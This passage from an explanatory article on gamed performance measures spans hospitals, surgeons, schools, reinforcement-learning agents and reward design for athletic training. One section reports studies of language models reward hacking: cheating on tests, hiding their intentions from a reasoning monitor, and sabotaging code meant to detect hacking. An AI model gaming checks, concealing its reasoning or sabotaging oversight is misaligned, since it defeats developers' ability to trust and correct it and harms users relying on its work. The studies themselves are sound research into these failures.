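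Staff clearly worked to meet the time limit. The same researchers report on the economics site VoxEU that in 2011–13, more than 10 per cent of patients left in the ten minutes before it. In 15 hospital trusts in 2006, 17 per cent of elderly patients left in the last 20 minutes before the limit, compared with 6 per cent of younger patients.

A spike like this shows that the target changed behaviour, but not whether patients were worse off. Gruber and colleagues estimated what waiting times would have been without the target by extending the smooth part of the distribution through the spike. Patients who left just before the limit had unusual treatment, partly because hospitals had moved some slower, more complicated cases forward into this group. The researchers had to separate this change in the mix of patients from any effect the deadline had on how doctors treated a given patient.

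Invented numbers show how the method separates them. Suppose 100 patients leave in the last hour before the limit. Without the target, 80 of them would still have left in that hour and 20 would have stayed longer. Doctors would have admitted 30 per cent of the 80 and half of the 20, or 34 patients in all. If they actually admitted 40, the target led them to admit six more.

By this method, the target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes, or 8 per cent. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients. The extra admissions used so few hospital resources that Gruber and colleagues consider them placeholders made to meet the target. These admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent. Yet among affected patients, deaths within 30 days fell by 14 per cent and deaths within a year fell by 3 per cent.

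The shorter waits probably saved these lives. The target reduced mortality more in groups of patients whose waits fell more, but the reduction did not vary with how many extra patients doctors admitted because of the target. The IFS, a British research institute, estimates that the target led to around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost similar to that of other treatments the health service funds.

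A weak point of these estimates is their assumption that, among patients with the same expected wait, doctors chose more or less at random whom to speed up. The patients they sped up were similar to the rest in age and predicted mortality, which supports the assumption, but doctors may have noticed things that the records omit. The method also assumes that the target did not change stays of under three hours. Average stays in the 15 trusts rose by nearly nine minutes between 2003 and 2006, so some patients who would have left early may have waited longer.

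Even so, this is the best evidence in medicine that a gamed target can help. Long waits seem to harm patients directly, so shortening the waits helped even though some admissions were a pretence. The Norwegian football trial found no such benefit from controlling the workload ratio.

The four-hour target also does not distinguish a patient who leaves after four hours and one minute from one who leaves after fourteen hours. In September 2026 the headline of NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) announced record numbers of patients seen within four hours, but that count can rise simply because more people come. The same month, *Investment in EDs has not cut lengthy waiting times as promised* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported on a review by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. The review found that performance against the four-hour target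 had improved gradually in recent years, but the share of patients waiting 12 hours or more had tripled since Covid, with more than 1.7 million people waiting that long. Overcrowding could produce this pattern without any gaming. According to *The association between long emergency department stays and inpatient length of stay*, the health service now also monitors 12-hour stays and penalises hospitals that do badly.

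### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. Pennsylvania followed in 1992, and both states also published figures for individual surgeons. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can find signs of illness that the database doesn't include. She can therefore improve her rate by refusing patients who are sicker than their recorded data indicate.

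Suppose 80 patients each have a 2 per cent risk of dying in surgery. Another 20 each have a 10 per cent risk of dying with surgery and a 25 per cent risk without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 3.6 patients die on average, and the published death rate is 3.6 per cent. If they refuse the 20 sicker patients, the published rate falls to 2 per cent, but 6.6 of the 100 patients die on average.

Early studies of New York's scheme looked at surgical patients and found large improvements. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) instead followed all elderly Medicare patients admitted with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons' choice of patients therefore could not affect who was in the study. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

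After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were 4 to 5 per cent less ill than the trend in other states would predict, judged by their hospital use in the previous year. Heart-attack patients in general showed no such difference. The chance of a bypass within a year of a heart attack rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 per cent, and all the increase was among healthier patients. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons admitted they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

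Healthier patients benefited slightly. Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by 0.5 points from a base of 5.5%. Their mortality rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis and did not change significantly in the other. One benefit of the report cards was that sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which the researchers used as a sign of quality. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the scheme did harm overall, at least in the short run.

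A coach can do the same thing without altering any data. If a club judges her by the injury rate among athletes who finish the season, she can lower that rate by dropping injury-prone athletes before the season ends.

### Did readmission penalties raise heart-failure deaths?

Since October 2012, Medicare has penalised American hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often within 30 days of discharge. The scheme first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?* estimates that one extra readmission could cost a hospital five or six times what it earned from an average stay.

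Readmissions fell, but deaths among heart-failure patients rose. A hospital can avoid a readmission by preparing patients better for discharge or by turning them away when they come back, so researchers asked whether the penalties had caused the increase in deaths. The first prominent report, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality* (Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2018), covered 115,245 heart-failure patients. Their readmission rate fell from 20.0 to 18.4 per cent, while deaths within a year rose from 31.3 to 36.3 per cent.

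Two larger studies of Medicare records then reached different conclusions. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) found that deaths after discharge rose faster once the government had announced the scheme in 2010. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) found that these deaths had been rising since 2007, with no significant change in the trend. *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) used the fact that some hospitals had much more reason than others to expect a penalty.

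| Study | Comparison | Heart-failure deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Before the scheme and after penalties began, 416 hospitals | 30-day rate rose from 7.2% to 8.6% |
| Wadhera and colleagues | Rise from each period to the next | 0.27 points before the scheme, 0.49 after its announcement, 0.52 after penalties began |
| Khera and colleagues | Monthly trend in each period | Up 0.004 points a month before, 0.010 after the announcement, 0.006 after penalties began |
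| Atul Gupta | Hospitals more and less likely to face a penalty | No meaningful effect |

The two Medicare studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In Khera and colleagues' figures, the trend steepened by 0.006 points a month after the announcement, or about 0.18 points over the 30 months before penalties began. Wadhera and colleagues put the extra rise at 0.22 points. Only Wadhera and colleagues call the increase significant, partly because the two teams tested different quantities. Khera and colleagues' confidence interval for the change in trend runs from −0.002 to 0.015 points a month, which is consistent with no harm or with more harm than Wadhera and colleagues found.

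The result also depends on when the count of deaths starts. Both Medicare studies counted deaths from the day of discharge. If a hospital gets better at keeping very ill patients alive until they go home, more of them will die afterwards, and a count that starts at discharge will make the improvement look like harm. When Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant increase.

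Other findings are also evidence against the penalties being the main cause. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* reports that heart-failure readmissions fell twice as much among Black patients as among white patients at the same hospitals, but mortality rose only among white patients. If turning patients away had caused the deaths, one would expect mortality to have risen more among Black patients. In *Trends in Mortality After Incident Hospitalization for Heart Failure Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, the 30-day death rate peaked at 7.4 per cent in 2013 and fell to 6.9 per cent by 2016, while the penalties were still in force.

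On balance, the evidence does not show that the penalties killed heart-failure patients, though it cannot exclude a small effect. The evidence is clearer that part of the improvement in readmission rates did not come from better care. Atul Gupta attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalties, along with a reduction in heart-attack deaths. But better care explains only about half of the fall, and the rest came from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted. An article posted by the Boston hospital BIDMC describes a University of Michigan report that found hospitals had also begun to record their patients as sicker, which lowered their adjusted readmission rates on paper.

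### Teachers who changed the answers

Some teachers go beyond drilling for the test and cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her pupils. In 2003 the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt published the first good estimate of how common such cheating was, using test records from Chicago's elementary schools for 1993 to 2000.

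Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. One was a class whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, since pupils usually keep most of what they have really learned. The other was an odd pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to several consecutive questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign can occur without cheating, but if the two were unrelated, only about one class in 400 would be in the top 5 per cent for both. They used the excess of classes with both signs to estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year.

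After Chicago began holding back pupils with low scores and putting weak schools on probation in 1996, cheating by teachers increased in low-scoring classrooms. In 2002 the school system let the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt choose about 120 classrooms for a supervised retest. Classes they suspected of cheating lost most of their score gains, while classes with large gains and ordinary answer patterns kept nearly all of theirs.

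Their estimate is a minimum because the method detects only crude cheating. Pupils whose teacher spends the whole year on test drills hand in normal answer sheets, even though they miss the teaching that the critics discussed by Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to protect.

### Simulated walkers and a boat that never finished

Learning programs also find this kind of shortcut, even though they have no bonus or job at stake. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed over the ground. Some lineages grew tall and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. Sims kept speed as the reward but let each creature collapse and settle before he began measuring. Changing when measurement starts would also help with a runner whose training program keeps her fresh for a daily time trial.

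In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program steered the boat in circles through a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. The boat crashed, caught fire and did not finish the race, but its score was on average about 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

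### Reward hacking in language models

Language models now write software and run machine-learning experiments. Developers often train them on tasks that a computer can score, such as passing a set of tests. A model can score well by solving the problem or by interfering with how the computer checks it, and several groups have measured how often models interfere.

In June 2025, the American research organisation METR reported reward hacking by o3, then OpenAI's strongest public reasoning model. Reviewers found it in 39 of 128 runs (30 per cent) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent) on a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suggests that the difference arose because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. On one research task, it cheated in every run. The model did not seem to misunderstand what people wanted, since it answered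 no all ten times METR asked whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions.

Counting hacks requires someone to read the transcripts and decide what is cheating. In October 2025 Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini avoided this by altering the tests in existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions. No honest solution could pass, so the pass rate measured how often a model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set of altered tasks from real software projects. It passed 54 per cent of another set, but only 9 per cent when the researchers let it stop and report the problem to a human. The tests were designed to provoke cheating, so these figures do not show how often a model cheats in ordinary work.

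Developers can reduce the problem. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models were about two-thirds less likely than the previous model to write code that merely satisfied the tests. But penalising visible signs of hacking can backfire. OpenAI researchers showed in March 2025 that a second model could catch most hacks by reading the first model's written reasoning. When they also trained the first model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and kept hacking, so its reasoning was no longer a useful indicator.

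In November 2025 Anthropic published evidence that reward hacking can lead to other misbehaviour. The researchers gave a model documents or instructions describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where they knew those methods would work. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to the reward. When asked to help with the code for a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in many tasks where it acted on its own.

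When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This suggests that the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour depended on the model having learned to treat cheating as wrong. The researchers had made the cheating methods easy to find, so the experiment shows that this spread can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

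Companies have since replaced these models, so the rates will have changed. The underlying problem persisted in Çağatan and Zhao's 2026 experiments, where further training made it worse.

### Which findings carry over to athletes

| Setting | Strength of optimisation | Stakes for those measured | Delay before harm shows | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments | Staff adjust case by case | Fines, managers' jobs | Hours to weeks | Patients |
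| Heart surgery and readmissions | Staff choose whom to treat | Reputation, large penalties | Weeks to a year | Mostly sicker patients |
| Schools | A few teachers cheat, and others may narrow their teaching | School probation, pupils held back | A year or more | Pupils |
| Language models | Very large numbers of training attempts | None for the model, commercial pressure for the developer | Often minutes, if someone checks the work | Users |
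| Athletic training | From one coach's judgement to millions of simulated plans | Selection, contracts, medals | Weeks to years | The athlete |

The multitask model applies most directly to athletic training, and even more strongly to a computer program than to a coach, because the program has no goodwill. Much the same lesson also follows from the surgeons' report cards as in medicine, which is that anyone who evaluates a training program should count every athlete who started it, including those who got injured, dropped out or lost their place.

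Jacob and Levitt's method would suit clubs well. A coach can check a sudden improvement against a second sign of cheating, such as a heart rate too low for the recorded speed, and then repeat the time trial under supervision. This is easier than retesting a school, and it would reveal within a day if someone else had worn the athlete's watch.

These rates do not apply to athletic training, because the figure for Chicago depends on that city's rules and those for language models depend on what the models could see and change. A program that ranks 62 sessions for a coach cannot edit its own scoring code, but it can still exploit a bad formula, as the boat did. Cheating is unlikely to spread to sabotage in such a program, because it has no general concept of cheating. A club that uses a language model to plan training would have more reason to worry.

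The four-hour target is an encouraging precedent only for measures that affect health directly. Capping an athlete's weekly training load might do that, but raising her heart rate variability probably doesn't.

In sport, unlike in hospitals and schools, the person who games the measure is often the one who gets hurt. Footballers still hide concussions and wrestlers still dehydrate themselves despite this risk, because they get their place in the team now and the harm may come later or not at all. An optimising program lacks even this deterrent, because harm lowers its reward only if its designers include a penalty for it.

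Proxy gaming is harder to study in athletes than in hospitals, schools or AI systems because the harm can appear late and the samples are small. A reviewer can often catch a language model's hack by reading one transcript, but overtraining syndrome can take months to develop, and a slow season can have other causes. Even a study of 3.2 million hospital stays for heart failure did not settle the dispute over readmission penalties, and the two sprint squads in the study by Hu and colleagues had only nine injuries between them.

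## Ways to specify a reward and to check it

Harm to athletes appears late and in small numbers, so a designer can't rely on it to detect a bad reward. She has to build protection into the program before anyone trains with it, by setting limits, keeping the program close to what coaches already do, or learning the reward from coaches' judgements. She can then check the result against outcomes that the program was never rewarded for.

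### Weights and limits

Most published training systems add performance and safety together using fixed weights. In an invented example, a program chooses among three plans whose effects the designer is assumed to know exactly. The last two columns give each plan's score when a percentage point of injury risk counts as much as 2 or 3 seconds of speed.

| Plan | Seconds gained over 10 km | Injury risk | Score at 2 seconds per point | Score at 3 seconds per point |
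|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 2% | 6 | 4 |
| Moderate | 20 | 8% | 4 | −4 |
| Hard | 60 | 20% | 20 | 0 |

At the lower weight the program picks the hard plan, and one runner in five gets injured. At the higher weight it picks the easy one. It switches at a weight of about 2.8, and no weight makes it pick the moderate plan, although that is the fastest plan with a risk below 10 per cent. Even at the higher weight, the program picks the hard plan if a model predicts a gain of more than 64 seconds from it, whether or not the prediction is right.

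Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position* that the same thing can happen in a simple continuous problem, where every fixed weight gives a solution that either breaks the limit or is far more cautious than necessary. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) notes that trying many weights finds only trade-offs on the *convex hull*, the outer edge of the set of possible results. This search would miss the moderate plan, which lies inside that edge.

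Weights are also slow to tune. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, a neural network could use at most half of its parameters, and finding a suitable weight took seven full training runs. They also object that a weight hides the decision being made. Cutting the injury penalty from 3 seconds to 2 looks like routine tuning, but anyone who reads the specification can see when a stated limit is raised from 10 to 20 per cent.

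*Constrained reinforcement learning* states the limit directly:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the policy's expected total reward, J_C is its expected total cost, such as the number of injuries, and d is the limit. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way to solve this, which combines the two in a *Lagrangian*:

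maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ acts as a weight on the cost, but the training process sets it. After each round,

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

where η is a step size. If the limit is 10 per cent, the measured risk is 14 per cent and η is 0.1 per percentage point, λ rises by 0.4. It falls again when the risk is below the limit.

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study of heating and cooling in buildings, points out that the multiplier constrains the average, not each step. With the three plans above, a program could give the hard plan to four runners in every nine and the easy plan to the other five. The average risk would be 10 per cent and the average gain 32 seconds, which beats giving everyone the moderate plan, but the four runners on the hard plan would face twice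 the intended limit. A designer who wants the limit to protect each runner should remove the hard plan before the program ranks the rest. The building study tests a version of this called *projection*, which replaces an action with one that a model predicts will meet the requirement, so its reliability depends on the model's accuracy.

In practice, nobody knows a plan's exact injury risk, so the designer has to limit something she can measure. If that measure is a poor proxy for injury risk, the constraint doesn't protect the athlete. For example, the runner whose load grew elevenfold in twelve weeks never exceeded her workload-ratio limit of 1.3. More generally, Laidlaw and colleagues note that constraints move the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints. Limits on things the program controls completely, such as weekly distance, are at least easy to enforce.

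Some designers instead reward staying in a safe range. In *medR* (2026), a study of treatment in intensive care, policies trained with this kind of bonus learned to keep patients stable without getting them closer to discharge. The researchers fixed this by rewarding improvement instead of stability. Similarly, a training program that gets a bonus each day a runner's readings are normal could earn it by never training her hard enough to improve.

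### Staying near what coaches already do

A program that learns from records is most likely to overrate the sessions that coaches rarely prescribed. The sprint system by Hu and colleagues counters this by using *conservative value estimates*, which lower the estimated value of sessions with little support in the records, and by subtracting a penalty equal to half the KL divergence between the program's choices and the coaches'.

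Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*. ECMO is life support that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The researchers sorted hourly readings from 78 children into groups of similar states and counted how often clinicians had taken each action in each group. The program may favour an action in a group only if its count there reaches a threshold, and the researchers tried thresholds of 5, 10 and 15. Otherwise the program chooses that action as often as the clinicians did in that group.

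| Policy | Estimated value (higher is better) | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates clinicians | −4.32 | 0.06 |
| Maximises reward where the records support it | −3.04 | 0.20 |
| Maximises reward without limits | −0.18 | 0.68 |

The restricted policy's estimated gain is only 31 per cent of the unrestricted policy's. The true difference is unknown, because the unrestricted policy's estimated value depends most on treatments that rarely appear in the records. That estimate may be too high, which is the kind of error the restriction is meant to prevent.

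Simulations let researchers measure the loss in true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties for reaching unfamiliar states, which worked well in the glucose task. In the traffic task, the best penalty closed about 84 per cent of the gap between the base policy and a program trained on the true reward. In a pandemic task, where the program set lockdown levels and the proxy left out their political drawbacks, the best penalty closed only 21 per cent of the gap. These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify because they had the true reward, unlike a designer of training plans.

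A plan's distance from past practice doesn't measure how dangerous it is, an objection that *MONA* (2025) lists among the shortcomings of this approach. Replacing an easy run with a walk may be just as unusual in the records as replacing it with sprints. Past practice can also be flawed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a numerical example in which a proxy overrates behaviour that is already common. Even with a limit on how far the policy could move, the true reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04 while the proxy reward reached 0.87. If a squad's coaches habitually make easy days too hard and the reward favours this, a program that stays close to their practice will do the same, perhaps more often.

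This kind of caution also makes results harder to interpret. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that on many standard datasets, conservative programs learned safe and effective policies even when every reward was zero or had the wrong sign. They did well because they stayed within the recorded behaviour, which was mostly sensible. A cautious program's success in training athletes is therefore weak evidence that its reward is right.

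Designers can combine both protections. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a standard formulation that maximises reward subject to limits on expected cost and on distance from past behaviour. Early stopping is a cruder alternative. The rule by Karwowski and colleagues stops training so early that a good deal of true reward is lost. If the true reward differs from the proxy by more than the designer assumed, the rule can still do as badly as no rule at all.

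### Choosing at random from the good plans

*Quantilisation* limits optimisation without measuring distance. The program ranks the plans in a trusted set, such as those a good coach would write, and picks one at random from the best tenth. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her main result, which is that the expected harm from picking in the best tenth is at most 10 times the expected harm from picking at random from the whole set.

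The bound holds because the program is at most 10 times as likely as the coach to pick any given plan. If one in a thousand of the coach's plans would seriously injure the runner, the program picks such a plan at most one time in a hundred. A program that always picks the highest-scoring plan might pick an injurious one every time.

The earlier invented examples of choosing among 1,000 plans show the trade-off. Each figure is the true value of the chosen plan, where 0 is average.

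| Errors in the score | Highest score | Random choice from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| One score in 100 far too high | About 0 | 1.6 |

Quantilisation loses nearly half of the benefit under ordinary noise but keeps most of it when errors are rare and very large, because only about a tenth of the plans it chooses from then have faulty scores.

Taylor also showed that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. A program that picks each day's session from the top tenth can be 100 times as likely as the coach to choose a particular two-day sequence, and 1,000 times as likely to choose a particular three-day sequence. The program should therefore choose among complete plans.

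In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning, so the reward-maximising program leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers beat the maximising program in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only when they copied the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. Carey also shows that the guarantee requires a proxy that errs by rating plans too highly. A speed reward that ignores injury fits this requirement reasonably well.

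The designer still has to choose the trusted set and decide how narrowly to select from it. *Embedded Agency* asks where the trusted set would come from. Narrowing the selection from the top tenth to the top hundredth will usually seem to improve results, but at some point narrowing may suddenly fail.

### Learning the reward from coaches

The remaining way to improve a reward is to base it on the judgement of people who know athletes, but every method for doing so also builds their mistakes into the reward.

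The Delphi procedure used to set the sprint system's first weights reduces random differences between coaches but does not correct a mistaken belief they share. If all three coaches have worked in squads where injured sprinters quietly leave, they may all underrate the harm of injury, and further rounds would only make them agree more closely on the wrong weight.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Hu and colleagues used to adjust those weights, gives misleading results when people's choices depended on information missing from the records. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of doctors who check blood pressure before choosing between two treatments. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, the method may rate one treatment as better and count the 25 per cent of doctors who chose the other as wrong. A coach who sends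 a runner home because she is limping would also seem to be wrong if the records contained only distance and heart rate.

Coaches' real errors cause the opposite problem, because the method treats a bad habit as a preference. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) tries to learn from imperfect clinicians by giving more weight to decisions where experts and non-experts differ. This should help with beginners' mistakes, but it can't correct those that experts also make. Someone also has to choose the experts, and a club that picks the coaches with the most medals may learn the habits of those who were given the most talented athletes.

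Coaches can instead compare whole plans. The usual model of such comparisons is

probability that the coach prefers plan A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

so a plan worth 2 points more wins about 88 per cent of the time. The program looks for rewards that best fit the coach's answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses comparisons economically by keeping the designer's written reward and learning only a correction to it. Each round pits behaviour from the program's current best policy against behaviour from a trusted one. Where the written reward already agrees with the answer, the method tries to leave it alone. Where they disagree, it prefers to lower the reward of the rejected behaviour instead of raising that of the preferred one, because most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too generous.

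In standard tests for reward hacking, including the glucose and traffic tasks, this method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the researchers generated the comparison answers from the true reward, with some random error. Real coaches can compare plans only on the harms they foresee. If a coach believes in very hard winters, he will prefer plans with them in every pair, and asking him more questions will only increase the program's confidence in that preference.

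Coaches who edit a program's recommendations also supply comparisons without extra work. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes learning from clinicians' overrides of an AI system's advice instead of treating them as errors. A training program could learn from the sprint coach's changes and rejections in the same way. But the coach might reject a session because of the weather or a booked track, so the program would also need his reasons.

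A further method questions the written reward itself. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes rewards as imperfect observations of what the designer wants, an idea that Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned into a calculation. They assume that the designer chose a reward that works well in the situations she had in mind. For each candidate set of true weights w, the calculation gives

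probability of w ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

φ describes the average behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's test situations, and P(w) is how likely w seemed beforehand. Z(w) corrects for candidates that would give a high score to almost anything. β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards.

Suppose a designer rewards speed alone and checks the reward only on plans of 30 to 60 km a week, where it works well. She might want speed at any weekly distance, or speed with a severe penalty above 70 km. Both possibilities fit her tests equally well, so the tests give no evidence for one over the other.

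| Plan | Value if only speed matters | Value if high mileage is harmful | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 km a week | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 km a week | 40 | −60 | −60 |

A program that maximises the written reward picks 100 km, while one that maximises the worst case picks 55 km. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists the second approach among the ways to plan with this uncertainty. In the original experiments, a simulated robot trained on grass and dirt learned this way to avoid lava, which its designer had never mentioned.

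The method can protect a runner from a harm only if at least one of the candidate rewards accounts for that harm. It can also reject good ideas simply because they are new. A coach's bias enters through the tests. If he approved plans that exhaust young runners, the calculation treats his approval as evidence that the plans are good, and a high β makes that evidence stronger.

### Checking on outcomes outside the reward

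None of these methods shows on its own whether it has worked, so the designer needs *held-out outcomes*, important results that she leaves out of the reward and uses only to judge the program. Injuries served this purpose in the sprint study. Outcomes stop being held out once someone uses them to choose between versions. Hu and colleagues set aside 15 per cent of their athletes to evaluate the policy, but then used that evaluation to decide whether to keep the policy. They acknowledge that those athletes no longer provided an untouched final test.

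Comparing training plans by injury counts requires many athletes. If 20 per cent of runners on ordinary plans get injured, a trial needs about 200 runners in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 10 per cent. Detecting a rise to 30 per cent takes about 300 in each group, and each sprint squad had only 35 athletes.

The comparison group should get as much attention from coaches as the program's group and follow a simple rule, such as a standard plan with an easy day whenever heart rate variability is low. Comparing the two groups shows whether the program's learning adds anything, and random assignment removes differences between squads. The sprint study had neither random assignment nor a comparison group that followed a simple rule.

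Before any athlete takes part, designers can search for failures by optimising the reward as hard as possible in simulation and asking an expert to examine the highest-scoring plans. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a medical chatbot whose developers reviewed about 50 high-reward conversations a day during training. Early on, they found that the model raised its empathy score by repeating sympathetic phrases while giving little information. An expert reviewing training plans should see the top plans mixed with ordinary ones, without their scores. If the expert finds nothing wrong with 50 top plans, up to about 6 per cent of such plans could still be bad, at 95 per cent confidence.

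Daily review by a coach is the last check, but it is weaker than it looks. The sprint system offered its coach three sessions each day, but all three could share the same flaw. A traffic light beside them showed the risk, but it depended on the workload ratio and on estimates of the program's own reward. If those were wrong, the light could be green for a harmful session. A coach who helped set the weights is also unlikely to notice what he left out of them.

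A falling number of rejections is also ambiguous. The program may have learned the coach's judgement, or the coach may have stopped checking closely after months of reasonable advice. A club can test this by occasionally inserting a clearly unsuitable session and counting how often he catches it before it reaches an athlete.

### A specification for twelve weeks of running

The following specification is an invented example for adults who run about 40 km a week, finish 10 km in about 50 minutes and want to get faster. Its thresholds are illustrative, and no trial has tested them.

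| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Goal | A faster 10 km after twelve weeks, with the runner healthy and still training three months later |
| Plans available | 200 complete plans that a coach has written or approved |
| Distance limits | At most 52 km a week, and never more than 4 km above the highest week so far. One run a day, at most 10 per cent longer than the longest of the past 30 days |
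| Intensity limits | Two days a week without running. At most two hard sessions a week, with 50 minutes of hard running in total |
| Reward | Seconds gained in a supervised 10 km on a fixed course in week 12, after a taper, up to 180 |
| Choice of plan | Three models predict the reward of each permitted plan, the program ranks plans by the lowest prediction, and it picks at random from the top 20 |
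| Held-out outcomes | Injuries, illness, signs of under-eating, dropouts, and a second 10 km three months later |
| Stopping rule | Pain or illness ends the plan until a clinician clears the runner. A poor 5 km test in week 3, 6 or 9 brings an easy week and a review by the coach |

The reward has a single term because the limits cover the harms that the designer can foresee, and the held-out outcomes are there to catch the rest. The cap of 180 seconds is a 6 per cent improvement, close to the average for the adjusted plan in the 12-week trial by Nuuttila and colleagues. A plan gets no extra reward for a predicted improvement above the cap. A 5 km test counts as poor if the runner is more than 3 per cent slower than at the start, or if she is more than 1.5 per cent slower and rates at least five parts of daily life, such as sleep and soreness, as worse than normal.

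The specification handles load inflation best. The distance limit stays at 52 km a week however much she has been running, unlike a cap on the workload ratio. The limit on hard running also stops the program from replacing distance with intensity. The program could still favour plans with a lot of steep downhill running, which neither limit covers, so the coach has to check the routes before approving a plan.

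The reward contains no heart-rate measure, so overreaching can't raise it by lowering the heart rate. Detecting overreaching is harder, because the overreached runners studied by Bellenger and colleagues slowed by only about 1.9 per cent on average. Given the normal variation in their 5 km test, the 3 per cent threshold would catch a runner who had slowed by that much only about 27 per cent of the time. If the runner answered the questionnaire honestly, the lower threshold would do so about 58 per cent of the time. The limits on training therefore provide most of the protection, because they forbid the daily running that those runners did.

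Under-reported fatigue does less damage here than in a program that learns from wellness scores, because neither the reward nor the models use the runner's answers. If she hides her tiredness, she can't make the program learn that hard sessions are harmless. She can still avoid an easy week, because without her report only the less sensitive threshold can trigger one. The answers should go to someone who has no say in team selection, which reduces her reason to lie but doesn't remove it.

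The program also has a harder time exploiting a model's errors, because it can only choose plans from the coach's list. It can't prescribe maximal training every day, even if the fitness–fatigue equation predicts good results, because that plan isn't on the list. Suppose the coach has approved one harmful plan by mistake and all three models overrate it. A program that always chose the plan with the highest prediction could give it to all 300 runners in a trial, while one that chose at random from the top 20 would give it to about 15.

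Random choice helps much less if all three models overrate hard training in general. Most of the top 20 would then be the hardest plans that the limits allow, and the coach would accept each of them. The runners might even get faster, so the designer couldn't detect the mistake from the reward or the 5 km tests. The only sign would be extra injuries compared with the group on the simple rule, and the designer would have to follow both groups for the full six months to count them.
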